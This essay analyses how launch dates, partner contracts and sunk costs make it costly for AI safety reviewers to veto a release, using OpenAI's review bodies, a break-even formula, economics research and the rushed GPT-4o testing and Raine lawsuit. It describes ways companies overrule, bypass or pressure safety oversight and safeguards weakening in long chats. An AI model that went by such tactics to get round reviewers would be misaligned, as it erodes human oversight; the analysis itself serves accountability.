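# How launch dates and partner commitments make AI safety vetoes too costly to use

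## Who can stop an AI release, and what happens before they decide

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public. Some have given a person or a committee a veto, the formal power to stop or postpone a model's release, to use if the results are bad. The same companies also announce launch dates, book events, sign customers and buy advertising, and they can do all of this before the veto holder has decided. The holder can still use the veto after that, but doing so means disappointing an audience, breaking a contract or writing off a campaign.

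Developers publish safety frameworks that set out which tests and safeguards a model needs before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. They share thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy), and protective measures for deployment. Outsiders can trace OpenAI's decision-making chain in some detail because the company has published it and former insiders testified under oath at a trial in 2026.

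### From training to release

A release passes through roughly seven steps, which overlap in practice.

After training a model, a company may use it internally well before anyone outside sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), internal deployment under close monitoring, and external deployment. Safety review can start as early as training, when the company has little to announce and nothing to sell. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts.

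Staff then test the model for dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they look for three kinds: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. These capabilities could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Every covered model goes through automated tests with warning levels fixed in advance, and the results go into a Capabilities Report. Slower "deep dives" may follow, in which experts attack the model or outside laboratories run studies. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of it. If more testing can always turn up more, it ends only when someone judges the evidence sufficient or a scheduled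 date arrives.

The third step is to build safeguards, and the amount of work depends on the test results. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Typical measures are training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, and limiting access to vetted users. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways the harm could happen, the measures against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk.

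A model's risk classification can change late. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI's model Astra had come near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model over the threshold, the company's first at that level, and called for stronger safeguards. Any launch plan based on the earlier assessment would have had to account for the later one.

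Around this time, the model may go to early-access customers, companies that get it before release, often to build on it or to be quoted at launch. Commitments usually start at this stage. A commitment is any act before clearance that increases the losses from not releasing on time. Early access has a safety use, and OpenAI's framework lists trusted customer relationships and gradual deployment to wider groups of users, with monitoring for abuse, among its possible safeguards. But a customer that has rebuilt a product around the new model also stands to lose if the model does not arrive.

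The fifth step is setting the launch date. While the date is an internal target, moving it requires little more than rearranging work. Moving it becomes harder once the company has announced it, written it into a contract or hired a hall for it. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024. A fixed date also limits the review window, the time reserved for testing and deciding after the release version is delivered. If training runs late and the date doesn't move, the window shrinks.

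The review body, meaning whoever holds the veto, then decides. A clearance is its recorded decision that a particular version may be released. Developers keep adjusting models until late in the process, and a clearance for last week's version does not automatically cover this week's. Finally, the developer releases the model. It can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of published weights.

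Standard risk management follows a similar order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages. An organisation plans, which includes deciding how much risk it will accept, then identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against its criteria, and mitigates them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Setting a launch date early keeps this order on paper, because the evaluation still comes before the launch. But the company has already decided when to launch, which is one of the questions the evaluation was meant to settle.

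### Who holds the veto

OpenAI's framework involves three levels of authority. The lowest is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It reads the Capabilities Report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It then reads the Safeguards Report and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose additional ones. The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms.

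The group has no formal veto. It makes recommendations to the chief executive or a designee, who decides whether to go ahead and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a release by staying silent or delaying. In the framework's wording, it lacks "the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive is also responsible for revenue, customers and public announcements, so the person deciding on release will often have made or approved the commitments that depend on it.

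The board of directors, with its Safety and Security Committee, is above both. Peters reports in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that OpenAI gave this committee authority in September 2024 to delay launches over safety concerns, with company leadership to brief it on the safety evaluations of major models. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The power to reverse is a real veto, but it applies after leadership has approved a launch, when most of the commitments are likely to be in place.

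The committee's independence is in dispute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, places the committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2026, *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, counted only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who did not also sit on the company's board. They were Zico Kolter, who chaired the committee when it gained its power to delay, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The critics see a structural conflict of interest. The overlap means that nine people who oversee the nonprofit's mission also oversee the business whose launch they might have to stop, though it does not show that any director would put a launch ahead of a safety concern.

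Parts of this arrangement were changing in 2026. The May document still refers readers to the 2025 framework for the details of who decides on deployment, but Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting that framework by August. A committee that cannot get its tests run has little basis for refusing a release, whatever its formal powers, and it was disputed whether OpenAI still had the team that supplied this evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July; OpenAI replied that the team still existed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

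An earlier body, the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with its major investor, Microsoft, had a stronger position on paper. According to OpenAI's statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit (OpenAI, 2023), the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold, and GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. It had no say over whether to train a model. Its approval came before deployment, so a refusal would have stopped a release without anyone having to reverse an earlier approval. Neither the 2025 framework nor the May 2026 document mentions this board.

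Which models had to go through safety review became an issue in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that chief executive Sam Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe him (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom that Musk's lawyer contended Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

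### Four ways to weaken a veto

A company can release a model against its reviewers' wishes in several ways, which leave different evidence and call for different remedies.

Someone with higher authority can hear a safety objection and release the model anyway. OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group without breaking any rule, since the group only makes recommendations.

It can bypass them, so the model goes out without their decision, perhaps on the grounds that the model is outside their remit. Murati testified about an alleged bypass.

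Withholding information from reviewers can leave them unaware that there is anything to decide, or lead them to decide on incomplete results. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, testified at the same trial that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

A launch date or partner commitment can also raise the cost of a veto, meaning what the developer loses from the moment of decision onward if release is stopped or postponed. This can happen even when the reviewers get the complete file and meet on schedule, and the company would obey a refusal. Suppose a developer has announced that a model will launch on Tuesday, and on the Friday before, the reviewers ask for two more weeks of testing. A month earlier, that delay would have meant rearranging some work. Now the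 developer would have to retract the date publicly and perhaps compensate customers, although the model and its risks are the same.

Under OpenAI's framework, when the Safety Advisory Group asks for more work on a model, it should try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", provided they still reduce the risk of severe harm. That is a sensible rule for a committee inside a company. But announcing a launch date makes postponement more disruptive, which gives the group a reason to look for a milder request.

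The older term for a move of this kind is a fait accompli, a step taken before others can decide on it, so that they must accept it or take on the difficulty of undoing it. A release without clearance is the clearest example. An announced date is a weaker one because the reviewers can still refuse, though the announcement makes refusing harder. A date is not a fait accompli if the reviewers agreed to it beforehand, knowing how hard it would be to move, even if it later turns out to be inconvenient.

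When a company overrules its reviewers, bypasses them or withholds information from them, it leaves traces that an investigator can look for, such as a recorded objection, a missing decision or a report that never reached the committee. But if reviewers approve a model because a delay would be too disruptive, their clearance looks the same as one given because they found the model safe. To tell which it was, an outsider has to compare the dates when the company announced the launch, the final version reached the testers, the tests finished and the reviewers signed.

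### Effect and intention

A commitment can make a veto more expensive without anyone intending it to. If an events team reserves a venue in March for a May launch because good venues fill up, postponing the launch will incur a cancellation fee, even if nobody on the team has heard of the safety review. The fee would be the same if an executive had chosen the date to pressure the reviewers. Contracts and calendars are enough to establish that a commitment raised the cost of a veto, but establishing that someone intended this requires messages or testimony about what people knew and wanted.

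Most launch dates have legitimate uses. Engineers need to know when to have computing capacity ready, support staff need time to learn the product, and customers want to test their own software against the new model before they switch. A date can also help the safety review. OpenAI writes in its framework that safeguarding stronger models "will require more planning and coordination", and outside experts, who have other work, are easier to engage for a known week than for an unknown one. A committee could also hold up a release by never deciding, which the rule against filibusters is meant to prevent.

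A launch date alone is weak evidence of whether the veto still works. It matters more whether the company fixed the date before or after clearance, who outside the company is relying on it, and how hard it would be to move. An internal target can be enough to coordinate most of the work and still be easy to change. If the same date is printed on an invitation, more people plan around it, and the company will have to write to each of them if the reviewers say no.

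## How a commitment changes the reviewer's decision

A reviewer who stops a release accepts a fairly certain loss to avoid an uncertain one. Four quantities describe this choice. Let *p* be the probability that releasing the model now causes serious harm, and *H* the size of that harm in money. *B* is the value of releasing now instead of waiting until the danger has gone. *C* is the extra loss that commitments add if the reviewer stops the release, such as credits owed to customers or the cost of cancelling an event.

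Releasing the model brings an expected harm of *p* times *H*. Stopping it costs *B* + *C*. A veto therefore pays when

*pH* > *B* + *C*

and the break-even probability, above which stopping a release is worth its cost, is

(*B* + *C*) / *H*.

A commitment raises *C* but doesn't change *p* or *H*, so a reviewer has to see more risk before stopping makes sense.

### A worked example

These figures are invented. Suppose the harm would cost $2 billion and releasing now is worth $40 million. With no commitments, the break-even probability of harm is 40/2,000, or 2%.

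The developer then announces a launch and signs customers. If the reviewer stops the release, the developer will owe the customers $50 million in credits, lose $20 million on the event and in reputation, and spend $10 million buying advertising again for the new date. *C* is now $80 million, and the break-even probability is 120/2,000, or 6%.

A reviewer who puts the probability of harm at 4% expects $80 million of harm. Before the commitments, a veto would cost $40 million, so the reviewer stops the release. Afterwards, a veto would cost $120 million, so the reviewer approves it. A reviewer who put the risk at 1% would approve in both cases, and one who put it at 10% would refuse in both. The commitments change the decision for reviewers whose estimates fall between 2% and 6%, and these are the close cases that a committee exists to decide.

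The break-even probability tripled because *B* + *C* is three times *B*, and it would triple for any size of harm. If *H* is $200 billion, which is on the scale of OpenAI's "severe harm", the commitments raise the break-even probability from 0.02% to 0.06%. A round of tests probably could not distinguish those two risks, so for the worst harms the formula gives a reviewer little practical help, with or without commitments.

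Now suppose the developer has also spent $25 million on advertisements that have already run. This is a sunk cost because the money is gone whether or not the model comes out, so the break-even probability stays at 6%. A reviewer who added it by mistake would get 145/2,000, or 7.25%, and would then approve a model with a 7% risk that ought to be stopped. The $10 million for new advertising does count, even though both sums might appear under "marketing" in the accounts, because the developer will spend it only if the launch moves. Likewise, a non-refundable deposit on a hall is sunk, while a cancellation fee is part of *C*.

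### The price of one more week

Reviewers often want more time rather than an outright stop. Suppose that another week of testing would cost $10 million in lost sales and have a 75% chance of catching the fault, if there is one, and that the fault is cheap to fix once found. For the reviewer who puts the chance of a fault at 4%, the week prevents three quarters of an $80 million expected harm, so it is worth $60 million. Before the announcement, the extra week is the best choice available, with a net gain of $50 million compared with $40 million from stopping the release.

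After the announcement, the same one-week delay means missing the date. That adds the $80 million in other losses, so the delay costs $90 million and is no longer worth it.

| Length of delay | Cost with no public date | Cost with a public date |
|---|---|---|
| One day | about $1.4 million | about $81.4 million |
| One week | $10 million | $90 million |
| Two weeks | $20 million | $100 million |
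| Four weeks | $40 million | $120 million |

Without a public launch date, the cost of delay builds up gradually, and reviewers can ask for as many days as the testing is worth. When there is a public date, the developer incurs most of the cost on the first day of delay, so a quick check of one doubtful result costs nearly as much as a week of careful work. After the date has passed, a second week costs only another $10 million, so the developer has little reason to hurry the remaining tests.

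With these figures, an extra week of testing is also never the best choice once the date has been announced. Before the announcement, it is better than releasing or stopping if the risk is between about 0.7% and 6%. Afterwards, the reviewer does better to release at once if the risk is below 6% and to stop if it is above 6%.

Actual losses will rarely be this abrupt. A customer may forgive a day's delay but not a month's, and some penalties grow with the length of the delay. The jump is largest when the damage comes from missing the date at all, however short the delay.

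### Making the alternative worse

Political economists have studied a similar problem in public spending. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a referendum in which an official, the agenda setter, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback that the law fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or zero. The setter wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want, so the setter proposes the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback.

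A voter who wants the town to spend $100 per household, and dislikes overspending as much as underspending, will accept as much as $120 if the fallback is $80. If the fallback is zero, the same voter will accept as much as $200. More generally, Romer and Rosenthal prove that under majority rule, when the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it further never reduces the budget the setter can get through and can increase it.

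One of their examples is a highway department that must pull down an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will agree to spend on its replacement. Standard cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. But if the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a sum that every voter would prefer to cut.

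School budgets in Oregon provide some evidence that this happens. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposed budget often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's budget in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

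In an AI release, the executive who proposes the launch is the setter, and the reviewers' fallback is no launch for now. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter cannot change the fallback. A developer can make it worse, because each commitment makes a refusal more costly, as if the highway department could damage the old bridge before the vote. In the worked example, every additional $20 million of *C* raises the highest risk that the reviewer will accept by one percentage point.

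Unlike the voters, reviewers can make a counterproposal, such as more tests or a smaller release. This gives them some bargaining power while a delay would cause little disruption. Once any delay means missing a public date, many counterproposals become too disruptive, and reviewers are left with something close to a yes-or-no choice.

### Formal and real authority

Romer and Rosenthal's voters know what they are voting on, but a safety committee may have a half-finished report. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain how someone who lacks information can hold the right to decide (formal authority) without having effective control over the decision (real authority).

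In their model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior can overrule the proposal. Each may or may not learn what the possible projects would bring. A superior who learns this picks the project that is best for the superior. One who doesn't approves the subordinate's proposal, since choosing blindly could be worse and their interests overlap at least a little. If the superior becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate effectively decides in (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. If the subordinate is always informed and the superior's chance of being informed falls from 80% to 30%, the share of decisions that the subordinate controls rises from 20% to 70%, although nobody's formal powers have changed.

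Aghion and Tirole then consider how urgency affects the superior's investigation. Investigating further might reveal a reason to overrule the proposal, but each extra day forgoes a day of the product's profits. The superior should stop when another day costs more than it is likely to gain. The shorter the product's useful life, the sooner that point comes, so urgent proposals get a cursory check. A superior who trusts the subordinate enough may not check at all. They add that company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only after the annual report or thesis is finished usually have to approve it.

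A safety committee that first sees a model in the week of its launch is in much the same position. The approaching date makes each further day of investigation more expensive, so the committee learns less. It also makes a lack of information a weaker reason to refuse. In Aghion and Tirole's model, doing nothing brings neither gain nor loss. After commitments, doing nothing brings a loss of *C*, which the committee has to accept if it wants to wait for the missing results.

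In the model, subordinates with real authority work harder on proposals because their superiors seldom overrule them. This is a good reason to leave product teams alone on most matters, but a weaker reason for a safety committee to do so, because its main task is to catch the occasional proposal that should not go ahead.

### Outsiders and careers

The formula counts a dollar the same whoever loses it, but a developer may not. The developer bears most of *C*, while much of *H* could fall on people who have no connection with the company. Suppose it expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business. If it counts only its own losses, it will act as if *H* were $500 million. The $80 million of commitments then raises its break-even probability from 8% to 24%, an increase of 16 percentage points instead of 4.

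Reviewers also have careers to think about. The drawbacks of a veto are immediate and visible, while nobody may ever be able to show that it prevented anything. Stopping can also look bad. For a doctoral dissertation, Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults. Participants rated decision makers who continued after a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. When there was no prior investment, the ratings reversed. The experiments did not involve safety reviewers, but reviewers appointed by company leadership, as on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, have reason to care how a refusal makes them look.

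### Money already spent

People sometimes consider sunk costs, even though the formula leaves them out. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company that had completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar. A rival had just started selling one that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last of the money to finish. Another group was told that the company had $1 million available for the same plane but had not started building it, and only 10 of 60 said they would go ahead.

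When Arkes and Blumer asked new groups how likely the plane was to succeed financially, those with money already in the project gave an average of 41 out of 100, and those without gave 34. If safety reviewers react the same way, past spending could both lower their estimate of *p* and make them more willing to accept the risk.

They also found the effect outside the questionnaire. They sold season tickets to a university theatre and randomly assigned each buyer full price or one of two discounts. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with about 3.3 in each discount group. Over the last five, the groups did not differ significantly.

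Some people have tried to use this tendency. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, the executive said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Part of the reasoning is sound, since a nearly finished plant costs little to complete. That low future cost is a reason to continue, but the steel and concrete already in the ground are not a separate reason.

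In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action. He had 240 students allocate money between two divisions of an imaginary company. Some decided where the first $10 million went, and others inherited that decision. Each student then saw good or bad results and divided another $20 million. Staw found the strongest commitment among students who had made the first decision and seen it fail, and he explained this as a wish to justify their original choice.

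Later replications of the experiment have had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) found partial support among 400 participants. After bad results, people gave the division an average of $8.4 million if they had chosen it and $7.0 million if they had inherited the choice. Responsibility seemed to matter, but even the responsible group gave the failing division less than half of the money. The gap between the groups was also wider after good results than after bad ones, which does not fit Staw's explanation well. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects.

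The wider sunk-cost effect has better support. In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) combined 100 results and found a moderate average effect of about half a standard deviation. The effect was slightly smaller, at 0.44, for decisions on whether to continue a project. They found no clear evidence that economic training protects people from it. Arkes and Blumer's economics students did no better than others, even after learning about sunk costs in class. But most of the studies used imaginary scenarios, and only three samples consisted of non-students who knew economic decision-making well.

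The sunk cost bias may depend on whether real money is at stake. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the usual bias in hypothetical scenarios, but when participants had money at stake, those who had invested more at first were less likely to continue.

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) probably provides the most relevant evidence for a company. It covers mergers paid for in shares at a fixed exchange ratio, where market movements after signing could make the acquisition more or less expensive for reasons unrelated to the business being bought. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of cost reduced the rate at which buyers later sold the business by 8% to 9%. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the acquisition was still in office. This is concerning when the same executive approves a launch date and decides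 on release, as can happen under OpenAI's framework. A reviewer who had no part in the spending may find it easier to disregard what was spent.

Even so, the worked example does not depend on any bias. A reviewer who ignores sunk costs still moves from 2% to 6%, because the $80 million is a future cost.

### Should reviewers count the cost?

One could argue that the reviewer who approves the model at 6% has done nothing wrong, because the commitments have changed the facts and a good reviewer should respond to the facts. *C* is a real loss, since customers have made plans and some of them will suffer if the model does not arrive. At a 4% risk, stopping would cost $120 million to prevent an expected harm of $80 million.

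The calculation is correct on the day of the decision, but the developer's choice to create *C* before the evidence was in also has a cost. If the developer had waited, it could have stopped the release on seeing the 4% result, giving up $40 million in value to avoid $80 million in expected harm. Once it has committed, its best remaining option is to release, which leaves everyone together $40 million worse off than if it had waited. With a 10% result, the developer would have stopped the release in either case, and the commitments would have wasted the full $80 million. With a 1% result, they would have cost nothing.

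A developer can estimate the cost of committing early. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a 4% result and otherwise expects the tests to find no danger, committing early costs $10 million on average. Early commitments may well bring in more than that through extra sales or smoother preparation, in which case they are worth making. The comparison is useful only while the developer can still decide not to commit.

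If the committee stops the release, the developer bears most of the $80 million loss. If it approves the release to avoid that loss, the developer gets its $40 million from the launch, and outsiders may bear much of the expected harm. A committee that counts *C* in full can therefore protect the developer from the cost of its own bad timing by exposing other people to risk.

Always counting *C* may also encourage developers to make more commitments, since these can get a riskier model approved. If reviewers are known to ignore *C*, developers have a reason to keep it small. Aghion and Tirole make a related point that a superior who deals with a series of subordinates can benefit from keeping a reputation for intervening only in certain cases, even when this means a worse decision in a particular case.

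Ignoring *C* would be harsh on customers who had no say in the timing. A small firm that rebuilt its software around the new model may not have known that clearance was still pending. One compromise is to count the customers' losses but not the developer's spending on its own event and advertising. The credits should not be counted separately, since that money goes to the customers. But if the customers' losses come to $50 million, the break-even probability is 4.5%, and the reviewer who believes the probability is 4% still approves. If the contracts had instead made the credits depend on clearance, *C* would have been $30 million for the developer and the break-even probability 3.5%, so the reviewer would have stopped the release. The customers would also have had a reason to keep their old software running until the decision.

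## Announced dates and launch events

In the worked example, a public launch date made refusal harder while the evidence stayed the same. In practice, a date also affects the evidence by limiting the time available to collect it.

### How a fixed date changes a review

Suppose a developer announces that a model will launch in six weeks. It expects to finish training in two, which leaves two weeks for testing, one for the reviewers to read the results and decide, and one for repairs. Then training runs two weeks late. The launch date doesn't change, so testing, review and repairs have to fit into two weeks instead of four.

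Developers can speed up some safety testing by spending more money. Automated tests finish sooner on more machines, and twenty evaluators get through more conversations than ten. But a study of how people behave after a month of talking to a model takes at least a month, however many people the developer hires.

Testing, deciding and making repairs now have to fit into the same days. If the testers keep their two weeks, the results arrive just before the launch. Stopping after one week leaves time to act on the results, but the testers will probably find less.

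A late result also leaves fewer ways to respond. Engineers with three weeks left can retrain the model on the cases it got wrong and test it again, but with three days left they can only add a filter, switch off a feature or ask for a postponement. The extra week of testing in the earlier example was valuable partly because the fault was easy to fix. When there is no time to fix a fault, finding it helps only if it is bad enough to stop the launch.

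The date also shifts the burden of proof from the developer, who had to show that the model was safe, to the reviewer, who now has to show that it is dangerous. For example, a reviewer who initially estimates the risk at 4% is between the break-even probabilities of 2% without commitments and 6% with them. Without commitments, this reviewer holds the model back until tests lower the estimate below 2%, but with commitments, the reviewer releases it unless tests raise the estimate above 6%.

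The figures below come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. They assume that a sound model always passes the tests in the second and third rows.

| What the tests show | Risk afterwards | Decision without commitments | Decision with commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because nobody finished them | 4% | Hold | Release |
| No fault, but they catch only a quarter of faults | 3.0% | Hold | Release |
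| No fault, and they catch three quarters of faults | 1.0% | Release | Release |
| A warning sign 1.5 times as likely in a faulty model as in a sound one | 5.9% | Hold | Release |
| A warning sign three times as likely in a faulty model | 11.1% | Hold | Hold |

Testers can report that they found no problem whether they were hurried or thorough. Without commitments, this reviewer would approve the model on that report only if the tests catch at least about half of all faults. The reviewer would approve even an untested model once commitments are in place.

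OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness. Test results determine which safeguards a model needs, so if a test is too short to detect a dangerous capability, the framework doesn't require safeguards against it.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. That July, the *Washington Post* described how the company had tested it, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. The *Post* relied on three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. It also interviewed an anonymous representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who largely defended the company.

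OpenAI's leaders had set the launch for May. In April, the representative saw that time would be tight and agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited.

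Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. One of the three people complained to the *Post* that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and had "basically failed at the process".

The tests took one week, despite complaints from employees. This was the first big use of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had introduced to bring scientific rigour to the study of catastrophic risks. The representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". Afterwards, the team did not want to do it that way again.

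OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said it had run extensive internal and external tests and held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. OpenAI also promised to allow more time for the process in future, but reports of short testing periods for later models followed.

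Nobody quoted in the article disputes that the tests took a week or says that the model failed them. Many of the dismayed employees had expected it to pass. If they were right, the risk may have been low enough for reviewers to approve the model even without a fixed date, like the reviewer in the worked example who put it at 1%. The employees complained that OpenAI had treated its new protocol as an afterthought. That still matters for later models, because people who have seen a company fit its tests around a launch may expect it to do so again when the results are more worrying.

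The party invitation is the best-known detail of the story, but it probably added very little to the losses a veto would cause, because a company can cancel an office party cheaply. The invitation is better evidence of what the organisers expected, and it may have made an objection more awkward to raise. Whoever sent it may also have known nothing about the test schedule.

OpenAI kept the date internal for most of this period and announced only on Friday 10 May that it would stream a demonstration the following Monday. A postponement in April would therefore have disappointed no outside audience, but it would have required asking the company's leaders to change their plans and rebooking the evaluators.

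The fallback plan let reviewers reject the new version without cancelling the event. In the terms of the worked example, it removed much of *C*. However, an earlier version might share the fault or lack a feature that the company meant to demonstrate, and the plan depended on the team recognising an alarming result within days. Still, the plan shows that a company can keep a launch date and let its reviewers reject a version with fairly little disruption.

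OpenAI also kept the date by releasing less of the product. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that continuing safety tests delayed the voice feature until the autumn, after unclear communication had led many users to expect it at launch. The Decoder treats the delay as another sign of the rush, but it also suggests that safety work could still hold back part of a release even when the launch went ahead.

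Two former employees made broader criticisms. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He resigned in February, three months before GPT-4o came out, so his remark supports the claim of a wider pattern but is not evidence about this launch.

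### What the lawsuits allege

The launch became an issue in court after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT for months, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* repeats much of the *Post*'s account and adds three claims.

In their first addition, the Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, and that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. They also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They say OpenAI compressed months of planned evaluation into one week.

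The *Post* had reported a date set by leaders, complaints from employees and a week of tests, but none of the Raines' three claims. The Raines cite unnamed "reports" for the compressed testing, and no document or witness for the change of date or the overruling. They make their allegations about other people's conduct "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but doesn't know first-hand. This is normal at the start of a case, before the parties have exchanged documents. OpenAI did launch one day before Google's event, but that doesn't establish why it chose the date.

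The Raines also sued unnamed investors, who they say pressed OpenAI to speed up the release for financial or competitive reasons. Evidence of this would show that outsiders helped set the date, a claim nobody made in the *Post*'s account.

Some of the complaint's other evidence is weaker than it looks. The Raines describe an "immediate exodus" of safety researchers and mention that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. According to the *Post*, Sutskever had been absent from the company since the previous November, when he voted to remove Altman and then changed his mind. The launch may have affected when OpenAI announced his departure without causing it.

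The week of rushed testing in the *Post*'s story covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Another week of those tests would probably not have uncovered a problem in long, intimate conversations with a distressed teenager. To connect the launch date with Adam Raine's death, his parents would have to show in their lawsuit that the rush also affected other testing or the model's instructions.

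Figures in the documentation for GPT-5, a later model, have been read as showing that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in that test, but 73.5% when OpenAI later used conversations with several turns. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. The drop is large and directly relevant to the case, but more time for the original test would not have revealed it. The testers needed a test with longer conversations, and it is unknown whether they would have run one if the launch date had been later.

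The Raines also point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI issued the first version on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch. The family alleges that the hurry produced contradictory rules, which required the model to refuse requests for help with self-harm but also to assume good intentions and not ask users to clarify them. Five days is little time to find out how new rules work in practice. More time might not have changed them, though, since a company may keep a rule against asking about intentions because it doesn't want its product to interrogate people.

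OpenAI denies liability, arguing in its November 2025 response that Raine had misused the product, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company said in its filing that a full reading of the chats showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had ignored the evidence that it rushed the model to market without full testing.

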